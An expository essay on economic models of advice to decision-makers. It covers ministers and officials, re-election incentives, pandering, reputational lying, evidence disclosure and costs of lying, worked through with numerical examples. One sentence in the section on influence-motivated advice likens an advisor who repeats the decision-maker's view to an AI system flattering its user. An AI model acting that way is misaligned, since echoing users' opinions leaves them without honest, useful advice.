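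A bad minister who hears that a project is bad can build it, gain 1 point and lose her post, or reject it and have a 60 percent chance of a second term worth R + 1. She rejects it if 0.9 × 0.6 × (R + 1) is at least 1, so R must be at least 0.85. (Tomori labels re-election concerns "strong" whenever 0.9 × (R + 1) is at least 1, but his appendix also contains this stricter requirement.)

Now consider the official. The project is bad, and he advises a good minister. If he tells her so, he gains nothing this term. She stays with a probability of 60 percent, which gives him B. If she loses, it is to a challenger who looked better than she did, one whose chance of being good was between 60 and 100 percent, or 80 percent on average. The successor is therefore bad 20 percent of the time, and a bad successor will build the next project. The truth is worth

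0.9 × (0.6 × B + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54B + 0.072

If he calls the project good, she builds it, and he gains 1 point immediately. It fails and she loses the election, whoever the challenger is. Her successor is then bad half the time, so the lie is worth

1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45

He tells the truth if B is at least 2.55. For other values of θ and δ, the same calculation gives

B/I ≥ 1/(θδ) + 1 − θ/2

The formula printed in the article ends in (1 − θ)/2 instead, which lowers the threshold by exactly one half, to 2.05 in this example. An official with B = 2.3 would pass the printed test, but would get 1.31 points from telling the truth and 1.45 from lying. The printed formula appears to contain a slip, since it does not follow from Tomori's own inequality between the two payoffs. The correction does not change his main conclusion that honest advice is easier to sustain if the minister has a better reputation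 or the official cares more about the future.

A better reputation helps mainly because it makes her more likely to win if he is honest. If only 30 percent of ministers were good, B would have to be at least 4.55, because she would probably lose the election even if he told her the truth. If 90 percent were good, a B of 1.78 would be enough.

When the project is good, the advisor has no reason to lie. Telling the truth gets it built, and her chance of staying is 60 percent either way.

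The advisor is also more willing to be honest with a bad minister than with a good one. A bad minister who stays in office will build the next project, so keeping her is worth B + 1 to him instead of B. Given the same voter beliefs, he tells her the truth if B is at least 1.55. The threshold for a good minister is 2.55, so B must be at least 2.55 for an equilibrium in which he is honest with both.

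All these figures assume that voters always see a bad project fail. If they saw the failure only half the time and otherwise kept their original opinion of the minister, B would have to be at least 4.40. A bad minister would also need a stronger reason to follow his advice, with R at least 2.70.

### What a public record would change

Tomori's voters see how the project turned out but never read the official's report. Suppose parliament published the report after the election campaign began. If the project failed, voters would see that the official had called it good. They would no longer conclude that the minister was bad, because both kinds of minister build when an official they trust calls a project good. Her chance of staying in office would therefore be 60 percent after a false report, the same as after a true one.

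This would be fairer to her, but it would remove the official's reason for honesty. He could call a bad project good, get the decision he wants and still have the same chance of keeping the minister in office. The truthful equilibrium holds in the original model only because voters blame her for his advice.

Judging a minister by how she used the advice can therefore make the advice worse, even if it leads her to think more carefully. A published record would help only if the official also had something to lose from a false report, but Tomori's official keeps his job whatever he writes.

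### When she cares little about her post

The outcome is different if R is so small that a bad minister would rather have a project now than a second term. With the same numbers, this requires R to be at most 0.11. A bad minister then builds regardless of the official's advice, so only a good minister rejects a project. Voters who see a rejection therefore know that the minister is good and always keep her. If a project succeeds, they keep the minister with 60 percent probability, and if it fails, they remove her.

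(For values of R between 0.11 and 0.85, neither pattern is stable. If bad ministers always followed honest advice, the 60 percent chance of a second term would be too small a reward for doing so. If they never followed it, rejecting a project would guarantee re-election, and they would start rejecting projects.)

The report cannot affect what a bad minister does, so only the official's advice to a good one matters. If the project is bad and he says so, she rejects it and is certain to stay, which is worth 0.9B to him. Lying is still worth 1.45. He tells the truth if B is at least 1.61, which matches the article's formula, 1/δ + 1/2.

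This is well below the 2.55 needed when ministers badly want to stay. Stronger accountability makes bad ministers follow good advice, so rejecting a project impresses voters less. A good minister who takes honest advice then has a 60 percent chance of staying instead of a certain second term, so the official gains less by being honest.

Tomori does not derive the corresponding condition for a good project. If the official says that it is good, the minister builds it, he gains 1 point, and she stays with a probability of 60 percent. If he says that it is bad, she rejects it and is certain to stay. He tells the truth if

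1 + 0.54B + 0.072 ≥ 0.9B

which means that B can be at most 2.98. In general, the limit is

B/I ≤ 1/(δ(1 − θ)) + (1 − θ)/2

An official who gains more than this from keeping the minister in office hides good projects to protect her. Those projects then don't go ahead, although he wants them and the public needs them.

This upper limit assumes that voters cannot tell whether a rejected project was good. The article is inconsistent on this, because voters can observe whether the project was good in its description of the timing, but its formula for re-election treats every rejection alike. If voters could tell that a project she rejected was good, and thought no better of her for rejecting it, he would gain nothing by hiding it.

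If nobody builds a flood barrier, no flood can test it. In *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, Camara studies a related problem, in which an expert's advice affects how much the public later learns about whether the expert was right.

Tomori concludes that the minister's reputation does not affect the official's honesty when she cares little about her post, but reputation does change the upper limit of the range of B in which the official is honest. If 30 percent of ministers were good, the official would be honest only when B was between 1.61 and 1.94. If 90 percent were good, the range would still start at 1.61 but would extend to 11.16.

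### Which minister serves the voters better

Tomori also finds that if the advice is honest in both cases, voters do better with a minister who badly wants to stay, because even a bad one then builds only good projects in her first term. Recalculating his model confirms this. But the comparison leaves out cases where the advice is honest with only one of the two ministers.

To include them, suppose that a project has a 40 percent chance of being good, and that voters gain 5 points from a good project and lose 6 from a bad one. The table gives their expected total over both terms, with the second term again weighted at 90 percent. Where honest advice is impossible, a good minister ignores the report and rejects the project. A bad minister who strongly wants to stay in office also rejects it if voters would take building as a sign that she was bad.

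| Official's gain from keeping the minister (B, with I = 1) | Minister badly wants to stay | Minister cares little about her post |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.61 | advice worthless, −0.46 | advice worthless, −0.93 |
| 1.61 to 2.55 | advice worthless, −0.46 | honest with a good minister, 0.20 |
| 2.55 to 2.98 | honest, 1.54 | honest with a good minister, 0.20 |
| Above 2.98 | honest, 1.54 | advice worthless, −0.93 |

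The second row is the only one where voters do better with a minister who cares little about her post. There, the official's stake in her is large enough to make him honest if his honesty secures her a second term, but too small if it gives her only a 60 percent chance of one.

In the best cells of the table, the voters benefit because the official gains from his ties with the minister, an arrangement few of them would approve of. Those gains keep him honest, and stronger ties make him more reliable as long as the minister fears the voters. If she does not, strong enough ties lead him to hide good projects.

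### The official who wants her gone

So far, the official has either wanted the minister to stay or been indifferent. If he wants her replaced, V is negative, and accountability gives him a reason to mislead her.

Suppose an official wants what the public wants, and so loses 1 point from a bad project, but thinks this minister is doing serious harm elsewhere. In the first example, a false report lowered her chance of staying from 80 to 20 percent. With the same chances, he is willing to mislead her if removing her is worth more than 1.85 points to him. If the project had only a 50 percent chance of failing before the election, removing her would have to be worth more than 3.7 points. Reliable exposure therefore makes a friendly official more honest but a hostile one more dangerous, and a minister may not know which kind is advising her.

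She is safer if she does know what he wants. If she knew that an official wanted all her decisions to go wrong, she would ignore him, because their interests would be directly opposed, and MIT OpenCourseWare lists such games among those in which no report is informative. He could deprive her of useful advice, but he could lead her into a mistake only if she took him for a friend.

A minister will find it much harder to ignore a hostile official if he also has to carry out her orders. Ujhelyi (2014) studies such officials in *Civil Service Reform*. In his model, ministers choose policies, officials implement them or refuse, and voters see only what the officials have done. Ministers and officials can each be good, meaning they want what voters want, or bad. An official who disobeys is penalized, for example with a pay cut.

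Ujhelyi compares two systems. Without tenure, an official loses his job if the minister fires him or if she loses the election. With tenure, he keeps it whatever happens to her. Tenure can change how officials behave in the first term in two ways. Bad officials may stop carrying out good policies, which gets them the policy they prefer and removes a good minister. Good officials may start carrying out bad policies so that voters will see what the minister is like and remove her.

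Suppose the good official in Ujhelyi's model gains 1 point from a good policy and nothing from a bad one, and loses 0.8 points if he disobeys. Half of all ministers are good, and he values the next term at 90 percent of this one. The minister orders a bad policy, so he knows that she is bad.

If he refuses and puts the good policy in place, he gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points. The voters see a good policy and re-elect her. With tenure, he will face the same choice next term, so refusing is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 in total. If he obeys, he gets nothing now, but the voters remove her. Her successor is good half the time, and obeying is therefore worth

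0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54

So he carries out a policy he knows is bad. Without tenure, he would lose his job either way, because she would fire him for refusing and he would leave with her if he obeyed. He would then refuse for the 0.2 points. With these numbers, tenure changes his behaviour whenever the penalty for disobeying is between 0.69 and 1.

Politicians have long suspected their officials of sabotage. Ujhelyi quotes James Farley, an ally of Franklin Roosevelt, complaining that subordinates who disagreed with the president's policies were sabotaging his work. An official in the Reagan administration recommended not telling career civil servants what a policy was for or how its parts fitted together. This may make sabotage harder, but it also makes it harder for an honest official to give useful advice.

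Tenure also has advantages in the model. Without it, a bad minister can find out that an official is good by ordering a bad policy, and then fire him when he refuses. Under some conditions, she is less likely to give the order if she can't fire him. Tenure also keeps good officials in place for the next term, which can outweigh the harm done in the first term if enough officials are good.

The officials in Ujhelyi's model carry out the minister's orders rather than advise her, and they know nothing that she does not, though Ujhelyi mentions expert officials as a possible extension. His result applies only partly to advice, because a minister can disregard a report more easily than she can replace everyone who carries out her orders. But advisors have the same motive, and tying their jobs to the minister's has the same effect. Ujhelyi suggests leaving the most senior posts outside the tenure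 system, because officials who leave with the minister gain nothing by making her fail. In Tomori's terms, this raises B. It may make officials honest about bad projects, but it may also lead them to hide good ones if the minister is not motivated by keeping her post.

Ujhelyi's other suggestion is to combine tenure with protection for whistle-blowers. The American Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 created an Office of Special Counsel to protect them. A good official who can safely tell voters that the minister ordered a bad policy doesn't have to carry it out to show them.

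## Advisors who want approval, a good name or influence

An official who doesn't care who holds the minister's post has no reason to protect her, so the threat of an election cannot make him honest. He can also mislead her without wanting bigger barriers than she does. He may want her to approve one of his department's proposals, want a good name, or like being listened to.

### Getting something approved

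*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an advisor and an evaluator who would pick the same project from a list. They disagree only about whether to reject the whole list, because the evaluator has other uses for the money that don't benefit the advisor.

Suppose the official's department proposes a reservoir upstream and a wall along the river. The minister can fund one of them or give the money to hospitals. In Che and colleagues' numbers, the reservoir (their first project) is worth either 1 or 7 points and the wall (their second) is worth either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Only the official knows the actual values, but both know what the hospitals are worth to the minister.

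If the official always recommends the better project, he recommends the reservoir only when it is worth 7, so the minister can infer that value from his advice. When he recommends the wall, she learns only that the reservoir is worth 1. The wall could still be worth 4 or 6, which is 5 on average. A recommended reservoir is therefore worth more on average than a recommended wall (7 against 5), although before any advice the reservoir is worth less (4 against 5).

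If the hospitals are worth no more than 5, she accepts either recommendation and he can be honest. If they are worth slightly more, she would fund the reservoir on his advice but never the wall. If he found that the wall was better, he would still recommend the reservoir, since he prefers 1 point to nothing. But if he recommended the reservoir every time, she would learn nothing from his advice, value the reservoir at 4 and fund the hospitals.

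In equilibrium he sometimes panders. When the reservoir is worth 1 and the wall 6, he recommends the wall. When they are worth 1 and 4, he sometimes recommends the reservoir, which makes a recommendation for the wall stronger evidence that the wall is worth 6. She always accepts a recommendation for the reservoir, and accepts one for the wall a quarter of the time. When the wall is worth 4, he is therefore indifferent between the two recommendations, since a quarter of 4 points equals the 1 point he would get from the reservoir.

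| Value of the hospitals | How often he recommends the reservoir when it is worth 1 and the wall 4 | What she accepts | Her expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | never | both | 6 |
| 5.25 | 40% | the reservoir always, the wall a quarter of the time | 5.70 |
| 5.4 | 57% | the reservoir always, the wall a quarter of the time | 5.57 |
| Above 5.5 | his advice has no effect | neither | the value of the hospitals |

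When the hospitals' value is between 5 and 5.5, raising it makes the minister worse off, because the official panders more. An honest ranking would benefit her but not him. With the hospitals at 5.25, he expects 4.1 points when he panders. If he could commit to ranking the projects honestly, he would expect 3.5, because she would never fund the wall.

Che and colleagues find the same three ranges when project values can vary continuously, given some conditions on how they are distributed. The official is honest until the value of rejection exceeds the average value of the weaker-looking project in cases where it is actually the better one. Above that limit the official panders, and above a second limit the advice has no effect. In one of their examples, values follow an exponential distribution, so small values are common and large ones rare. If the two projects are worth 3 and 2 on average,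 the official is honest when rejection is worth up to 3.2, panders between 3.2 and 3.6, and has no influence above that.

The minister could let the official choose, which gives her 6 points in the example. Whenever he would pander, this is better for her than taking his advice. She could instead promise in advance to accept the wall exactly a quarter of the time. He would then have no reason to pander, and with the hospitals worth 5.25 she would expect about 6.1 points. (The article gives 6.6, but on its own numbers this is right only if the hospitals are worth 6.6.) To keep the promise, she would sometimes have to fund a wall she believed was worth less than the hospitals.

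Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* tested a simpler version on 80 students in 2011. Students acting as consultants knew which of two projects was better for a client, who could also choose an alternative of her own. When clients were known to favour one project, consultants recommended it more often than the other, and clients became more sceptical of that recommendation. The consultants earned the same from either project, so they lost nothing by recommending the worse one, whereas pandering also hurts the official in Che and colleagues' model.

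Neither study includes voters, so the effect of accountability has to be inferred. If it made the minister care twice as much about the value of every option, her choices and the official's advice would stay the same. But voters may notice a failed flood defence more readily than a missing hospital ward. Suppose the hospitals are worth 4.8, so the official would be honest, but building anything exposes the minister to blame that is as bad for her as losing 0.4 points. She now treats the hospitals as if they were worth 5.2, and the official begins to pander. The expected value of her decision, not counting the blame, falls from 6 points to about 5.6. Blame for building nothing would have the opposite effect and could make him honest again.

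### Not looking biased

An official may care about his reputation because he wants the minister to listen to him next year. Morris (1997) shows that this concern can make even an honest advisor lie. In his model, a good advisor wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, now and in future, while a bad one always wants her decisions to favour the same direction, whatever the facts. She doesn't know which kind she has, but she learns the facts after each decision.

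To see the problem, suppose that good and bad projects are equally common, and that the minister thinks the official is as likely to be honest as to be working for the builders. An honest official's studies are right 80 percent of the time. One who works for the builders always recommends building. If the official recommends a project and it turns out to be good, Bayes' rule puts the probability that he is honest at

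0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 44 percent

If the adviser recommends building and the project turns out to be good, the decision-maker still trusts him less than the 50 percent she started with. If the project turns out to be bad, her trust falls to 17 percent. If he advises against building, she knows he is honest, because an adviser loyal to the builders would never say that.

An honest official whose studies favour the project can expect the decision-maker's trust in him to be 39 percent if he says so and 100 percent if he lies. He has no private interest in the project, but if she distrusts him, she will ignore his good advice next year, so he may mislead her this year for her own benefit. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest view on one policy is shared by many racists.

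In Morris's full model, the biased advisor also cares about his reputation, so he does not always recommend the decision he favours. He still recommends it more often than the good advisor does, which makes that recommendation suspect. If the present decision matters enough, there is an equilibrium in which the good advisor always tells the truth, but if it matters too little, no information gets through in any equilibrium. The minister may therefore get honest advice about a major flood barrier but learn nothing from advice about a minor repair.

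The result also depends on which kind of bad advisor the decision-maker fears. If she fears one who is honest but poorly informed, a good advisor is tempted to hide findings only when they are surprising. If she fears one who is well informed but disagrees with her, and not always in the same direction, telling the truth improves a good advisor's reputation.

Chung and Harbaugh found a similar effect in their experiment. In one part, half the consultants earned twice as much from one project as from the other, while the rest earned the same from both. Clients could not tell which kind of consultant was advising them. When the project that paid the biased consultants more was better for the client, the unbiased consultants recommended the other one 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when everyone knew that every consultant earned the same from both projects. Clients did not seem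 to discount this false advice enough. The consultants were protecting an immediate sale rather than a long-term reputation, so the experiment supports Morris's mechanism but not his account of why an honest advisor cares about reputation.

Judging the minister by results would not remove this motive, since Morris already assumes that she sees the results. It might still affect the advice she gets in two ways, though both are inferences. If an election raises the stakes of today's decision, an official who shares her aims has more reason to be truthful now. If she is likely to lose that election, her trust next year is worth less to him, so he has less reason to lie to keep it, unless her successor inherits her opinion of him.

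### Seeming to know

A minister may also doubt whether her official is good at his job. Suppose 90 percent of projects of a certain kind are good. Half of officials always judge a project correctly, and the other half do no better than a coin toss. No official knows which kind he is. One official studies such a project and concludes that it is bad.

Good projects are so common that this one is still three times as likely to be good as bad. If the minister takes the advisor's report at face value and later checks it, she will put the probability that he is able at 67 percent if he was right and at zero if he was wrong. His expected reputation is therefore 17 percent if he reports "bad" and 50 percent if he reports "good", so he keeps his finding to himself.

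Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, cite several studies, including Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in which experts bias or overstate their reports to seem competent. They add that some questions have no answer, as a minister may find when good data on the river don't exist. An able expert learns whether a question has an answer and, if so, what it is, while a weak expert learns neither. Experts care mainly about seeming able, but the decision-maker does best if those who don't know the answer admit it.

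Suppose 60 percent of officials are able, 30 percent of questions have answers, and 70 percent of projects are good. The minister expects officials to be honest. The table shows how likely she is, on average, to think an official is able when he admits that he doesn't know and when he guesses that the project is good.

| What she can check later | Official who doesn't know | Says "I don't know" | Guesses "good" |
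|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the project was good | able or weak | 51% | 85% |
| Whether the question had an answer | able | 60% | 0% |
| Whether the question had an answer | weak | 42% | 30% |

In the first row, the expert is clearly better off guessing. If he guesses correctly, he looks fully informed, and if he guesses wrong, he reveals only that he didn't know, which he would also have revealed by admitting it. Backus and Little therefore find that checking predictions never gets an expert to say "I don't know".

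Checking whether a question had an answer separates able officials from weak ones. When a question has no answer, an able official can tell, so he knows the check would expose a guess and show that admitting ignorance was justified. A weak official doesn't know what the check will show. With these numbers he also does better to admit ignorance, because most questions have no answer. If 60 percent of questions had answers, able officials would still be honest, but weak ones would admit ignorance only 10 percent of the time.

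This check produces useful advice only if experts care at least slightly about the decision or the decision-maker also learns the true state. Otherwise, experts who know the answer have no reason to reveal it.

The word "never" in the result about checking predictions depends on two assumptions. The first is that experts care little or not at all about the decision itself. An official who cared enough about floods would admit his ignorance. The second is that the minister cannot treat a wrong guess as proof of weakness, because an able official without an answer and a weak one face the same choice when she checks only predictions. The usual definition of equilibrium would let her do so, and that threat can sometimes keep officials honest, but Backus and Little think it is not credible.

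Backus and Little suggest that experts should work under other experts, who can tell whether a question was answerable. They don't discuss voters, but their argument seems to imply that judging a minister only by outcomes does little for this problem. Parliament would do more good by asking whether anyone could have known the answer from the available data. It could ask this before the flood comes, and without paying officials for accuracy, which raises its own difficulties.

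### Truthful reports can hide bias

So far the minister has doubted either her official's motives or his ability, but in *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) she doubts both. The official advises her in one period, she sees whether he was right, and she then decides whether to keep him for the next. If officials care enough about being kept, both biased and unbiased ones can tell the truth in the first period.

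The minister then learns about the official's ability, because able officials are right more often, but not about his bias, because biased officials report just as unbiased ones do. So she may keep an able but biased official who will mislead her as soon as he has nothing to lose.

Suppose half of officials are biased towards building, half of projects are good, and officials' studies are right 90 percent of the time. If all officials report truthfully, 90 percent of reports are correct, and the decision-maker's official next year has a 50 percent chance of being unbiased, no matter whom she keeps. If biased officials instead report half of the projects that look bad to them as good, only 80 percent of reports are correct. But if she then replaces any official whose report turns out to be wrong, the chance that next year's official is unbiased rises to 55 percent.

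A minister who cares more about next year's decisions than this year's might therefore prefer some lying now. Voters faced the same trade-off between discipline and selection. But Pavesi and Scotti find that if unbiased experts lie to prove their integrity while biased ones tell the truth, the minister never ends up with better experts than under full honesty.

They also qualify Morris's result that a strong enough concern for reputation can destroy communication. This can happen when reputation is only about bias, but when experts also want to seem able, some informative equilibrium always exists if they care enough about their reputations.

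Accountability could change what the minister wants from her official, although this is again inference. If she may lose her post at the next election, getting good advice now matters more to her, and knowing whom to trust after the election matters less. Her successor could then inherit an official who has an excellent record but a bias that nobody has discovered.

### Choosing in advance what to reveal

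The last motive is the wish to have one's advice followed. Its effects are easiest to see by comparison with *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. As in the basic model, the official wants the project built whatever the facts, but here he can commit to a rule for what he will report before he studies the project. For example, he might publish the test that the project must pass and let an outside laboratory run it.

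Suppose the project has a 30 percent chance of being good, and the minister builds if she thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. If the official reveals nothing, she never builds. If he reveals everything, she builds 30 percent of the time. He does best with a test that every good project passes and that three in seven bad projects also pass. The project then passes with a probability of

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

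Half of the projects that pass the test are good, which is just enough for the decision-maker to build them. The advisor gets his project 60 percent of the time, twice as often as he would if the test revealed the truth. The decision-maker knows exactly how the test works but gains nothing from it. If she gains 1 point from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one, her expected payoff is zero, the same as if she rejected everything.

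All this depends on the expert's commitment. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) examines how much experts can gain without commitment when they care only about the decision. When the only choice is whether to build, they gain nothing, as in the basic model.

Accountability could make the committed official's reports more accurate, though this is an inference. Suppose voters punish the minister for a bad project one and a half times as much as they reward her for a good one. She then builds only if the chance of a good project is at least 60 percent, so the official has to design a stricter test. The test passes two in seven bad projects instead of three in seven, and she builds 50 percent of the time. If a good project counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, the public now gains 0.1 points on average instead of nothing. The same blame made advice worse when the official had two projects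 to choose between and could not commit.

### Wanting to be followed

Few officials can bind themselves in this way. Mutluer (2025), in *Influence Motivated Communication*, shows that an advisor's wish to have his advice followed can substitute for that commitment. A political advisor gains from influencing the government, perhaps because lobbyists then seek him out. In the model, the advisor benefits if the decision-maker says yes, and benefits separately if she follows his advice, whether it was yes or no.

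The decision-maker also has an opinion of her own, which the advisor cannot see. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common and her opinion is right 70 percent of the time. If he values being followed enough compared with getting the project, there is exactly one informative equilibrium. In it, he calls every good project good and also calls three in seven bad projects good.

The three-in-seven figure is the same as in the persuasion example, and for the same reason. A minister whose own opinion is unfavourable thinks the project has a 30 percent chance of being good. The advisor's favourable report raises this to exactly 50 percent, so she is willing to build. If he praised bad projects more often, she would ignore him whenever she had doubts, which he dislikes.

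Mutluer proves that this expert reports exactly like one who wants only a yes, doesn't care about being followed, and commits to his reporting rule before learning the facts. Both experts face the same decision-maker, who has the same private opinion in each case, whereas in the standard example she has none. The result also requires that her opinion not be too accurate, and the limit in this version of the model is about 71 percent.

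Only the expert behaves the same way in both cases. A minister always does what the committed official's report suggests. If the official instead wants to be followed, she sometimes rejects a project he has praised because her own opinion of it is unfavourable. How often she does so depends on how much he wants the project. If he cares only about being followed, she always follows his advice.

Her own knowledge changes how honest he is and how much she gains from his advice. The table uses the same payoffs of 1 for building a good project and −1 for building a bad one.

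| How often her own opinion is right | Bad projects he calls good | Her expected points without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 82% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 43% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.47 |

An official praises nearly everything to a minister who knows almost nothing, because she is easy to persuade. If she knows almost everything, she hears the truth but hardly needs it. Advice helps her most when her own opinion is right about 71 percent of the time. In Mutluer's account, the expert shifts from leading the minister to following her as she becomes better informed. He can guess what she thinks, and he recommends what she would have done anyway.

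If the advisor knows the decision-maker's opinion for certain, he simply repeats it, much as an AI system may flatter its user, and his advice is worth nothing to her. She gains from his advice only if she keeps her opinion to herself.

Accountability should therefore help a minister, up to a point, if it leads her to study a question before asking for advice. It does harm if it makes her decision predictable. Maskin and Tirole's minister rejects every project because voters will see only what she decided, so an official who wanted his advice followed would always tell her to reject. Mutluer does not model elections, so both effects are inferences. But the result about private opinions applies directly to a minister who has to explain her thinking in public. She would do better to publish her view after the official has reported than before.

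## Evidence, costs of lying and second opinions

Up to now the official could write whatever he liked, but in practice he often holds evidence the minister can check, such as a survey of the riverbed, a signed price from a contractor or the results of a load test. Suppose he can withhold such a document but cannot forge it. The minister then has to decide what to infer when he shows her nothing.

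### What silence tells the minister

Suppose a study has given a proposed barrier a score between 0 and 100. Every score is equally likely, and the official wants the minister to think as highly of the barrier as possible. If no official ever published a score, the minister would assume each barrier scored 50, the average. Officials with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once they do, an unpublished score must be below 50 and averages 25, so officials with scores between 25 and 50 publish too. The same reasoning applies to ever lower scores, until only an official with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

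Economists call this *unravelling*, and the argument goes back to a 1981 article by Milgrom. Here, an official who wants his project built regardless of the facts ends up telling the minister everything, because she takes silence as bad news, though in the basic model she could learn nothing from him.

This works only if she knows that he has a study. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) traces this exception to a 1994 paper by Shin. Suppose only half of officials have a study. The minister cannot tell an official who is hiding a bad score from one who has no score, so she rates any barrier without a reported score at 41, and officials with scores below 41 don't report them. If nine in ten officials had a study, that figure would fall to 24. A public register of commissioned studies should therefore help her even if it listed none of their results.

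Full disclosure also requires the decision-maker to know what the expert wants. In a model Dziuda published in 2011, she does not know this, and a biased expert never discloses everything. He includes some evidence against his own proposal because an honest expert would.

### An official who prefers things as they are

Unravelling also depends on every official wanting to push the minister's opinion the same way. Many civil servants would rather she changed little in either direction. Denisenko and colleagues find that an advisor of this kind may hide more evidence the better his evidence is.

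Suppose the minister must decide how much to change the yearly flood budget. The right change is equally likely to be a rise or a cut, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €50 million, which is the unit in the formulas below. The official wants only a fraction 1 − c of the right change. If c = 0.8 and the budget should rise by €50 million, he wants it to rise by €10 million. He can show or withhold a study, and he gets a reward Ψ for showing it, such as promotion or future influence.

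The study contains random error, so the minister makes only part of the recommended change. If the recommended change is s, she changes the budget by ks, where k = θ/(1 + θ) and θ is the study's precision. At θ = 1, the error is typically as large as the right change, and she makes half the recommended change. At θ = 9, she makes nine tenths of it.

If he shows the study, the budget moves by ks, although he would like (1 − c)ks, so it ends up too far by cks. If he withholds it and she leaves the budget alone, it falls short of his wish by (1 − c)ks. With squared losses, he shows the study when

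c²k²s² − Ψ ≤ (1 − c)²k²s²

which simplifies to

k²s²(2c − 1) ≤ Ψ

If Ψ is 0.3, he shows any study that would move the budget by up to √(0.3/0.6) = 0.71 units, or about €35 million, and hides the rest. Suppose a study recommends a rise of €60 million. If its precision is 1, the minister would raise the budget by €30 million, so he shows it to her, but if its precision is 9, she would raise it by €54 million, so he hides it. Over all possible findings, he hides 32 percent of studies at a precision of 1 and 46 percent at a precision of 9.

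His silence tells her that the finding was large, but not whether it favoured a rise or a cut. Her best guess remains no change, so silence costs him nothing beyond the reward, and the evidence does not unravel. (If c is one half or less, he is close enough to her views to show everything.)

The table gives the minister's typical miss, measured as in the basic model. Without any evidence it would be €50 million.

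| Precision of the study | Share he withholds if free to choose | Typical miss if he is free to choose (€ million) | If he must show a study he already has | If he must show any study but need not make one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16% | 47.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| 1 | 32% | 47.5 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 9 | 46% | 47.9 | 15.8 | 50 |

When the advisor is free to choose what to disclose, the minister does slightly better with the least precise of the three studies. The differences are tiny because he hides the findings that matter most to her, however precise the study is. Denisenko and colleagues show that a decision-maker prefers an advisor of limited competence whenever the reward for disclosure is small enough. With a larger reward, she can always gain from a sufficiently more competent one.

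The result depends on the kind of disagreement. If officials instead wanted a fixed amount more than the right sum, as in the basic model, more competent officials would disclose more often.

### When disclosure is compulsory

Parliament might respond by requiring officials to show the minister every study. This works if the studies already exist, and it helps most where officials are most competent. But an official who knows he must show whatever he finds may decide not to investigate.

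Before commissioning a study, the official has to weigh the reward against the average over all possible findings. The average of k²s² is k, so he commissions a study only if k(2c − 1) ≤ Ψ. In the example, the precision can be at most 1, and at that level he is only just willing. An official capable of a precision of 9 commissions nothing, and the minister decides blind. Denisenko and colleagues work this out for an official who wants no change (c = 1), where the highest precision he accepts is θ = Ψ/(1 − Ψ). If he were not compelled to disclose the findings, he would always commission a study that cost him nothing, since he could bury a finding he disliked.

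The advisor cannot protect himself by ordering a rough study. The minister does not see how careful the study was and assumes he did his best, so she would react to a rough study's result as strongly as to a careful study's. Rough studies also produce extreme results more often. In other models, by Di Pei and by Gentzkow and Kamenica, the advisor has more freedom to choose what kind of study to run, and compulsory disclosure makes no difference.

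In one of the article's examples, leaders of the U.S. Defense Department commissioned a study of the department's business operations and restricted its circulation after it found far more waste than they had expected. If a rule had guaranteed publication, they might not have commissioned the study.

A minister who answers for the outcome can also reward evidence generously, whatever it shows. In the example, doubling the reward to 0.6 would make the official willing to commission a study of any precision and show her the result.

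### When a lie costs something

The official can often falsify a report, but he has reasons not to. An auditor may catch him, adjusting the figures may take weeks, or he may dislike lying. Kartik adds these to the basic model as a cost of lying, and assumes that each further step from the truth adds more to that cost than the last.

Suppose the official who always wants to spend €15 million more than the right sum is also hurt by exaggerating, as much as by a budget that misses his ideal by the same amount. When the right sum is €120 million, he reports 135, and the minister subtracts 15 and spends 120. In the basic model this could not last, because he would then report 150. Here, reporting 150 would get him the budget he wants but double his exaggeration, and the added harm to him would be three times the gain. He would not gain by reporting 120 either, because the minister would take that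 to mean 105.

Kartik calls this *language inflation*. The official bears the cost of exaggerating but deceives nobody, because the minister expects inflated figures. He exaggerates anyway because the minister would misread an accurate figure.

The adviser can inflate his claim only up to €300 million, so in the example he reports that figure whenever the right sum is above about €279 million. When the right sum is lower, the minister can work it out exactly from his report. Her typical miss is under €2 million, compared with €38 million when lying cost him nothing and €15 million if she let him set the budget. Kartik finds more generally that once lying is costly enough, asking for advice can be better than delegating, however biased the adviser is.

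If lying cost him only a tenth as much, he would claim about €292 million when the right sum was €164 million. When the right sum was higher than that, he could tell the minister only whether it was below or above roughly €202 million. As the cost of lying falls towards zero, his claims become more exaggerated and she learns less from them. When the cost is very high, his reports are close to the truth.

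In the re-election model, parliament could publish the official's advice without leading him to lie if this kind of penalty for lying were large enough. For example, an inquiry might penalise him for a report that his own files contradict.

### Honesty in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that many people avoid lying even when nobody will punish them. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) told one student how two options would divide money between that student and a stranger. The student sent the stranger a message saying which option would pay the stranger more, and the stranger chose without seeing the amounts. When a successful lie gained the student $1 and cost the stranger $1, 36 percent of students lied. When it gained the student $1 but cost the stranger $10, only 17 percent did. When it gained the student $10 and cost the stranger $10, 52 percent did. About 78 percent of the strangers followed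 the message.

These senders cared about the harm a lie would do as well as the lie itself, whereas the cost of lying in Kartik's model depends only on how far the report departs from the truth. An official who can see that a bad project would end the minister's career may therefore be more reluctant to mislead her. This is a guess based on students who played for a few dollars with people they would never meet.

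Cai and Wang (2006) had students play a version of the basic model. As the theory predicts, messages carried less information when the two players' interests were further apart. But senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than it predicts. The basic model may therefore underestimate how honest and trusting people are, at least when they are inexperienced.

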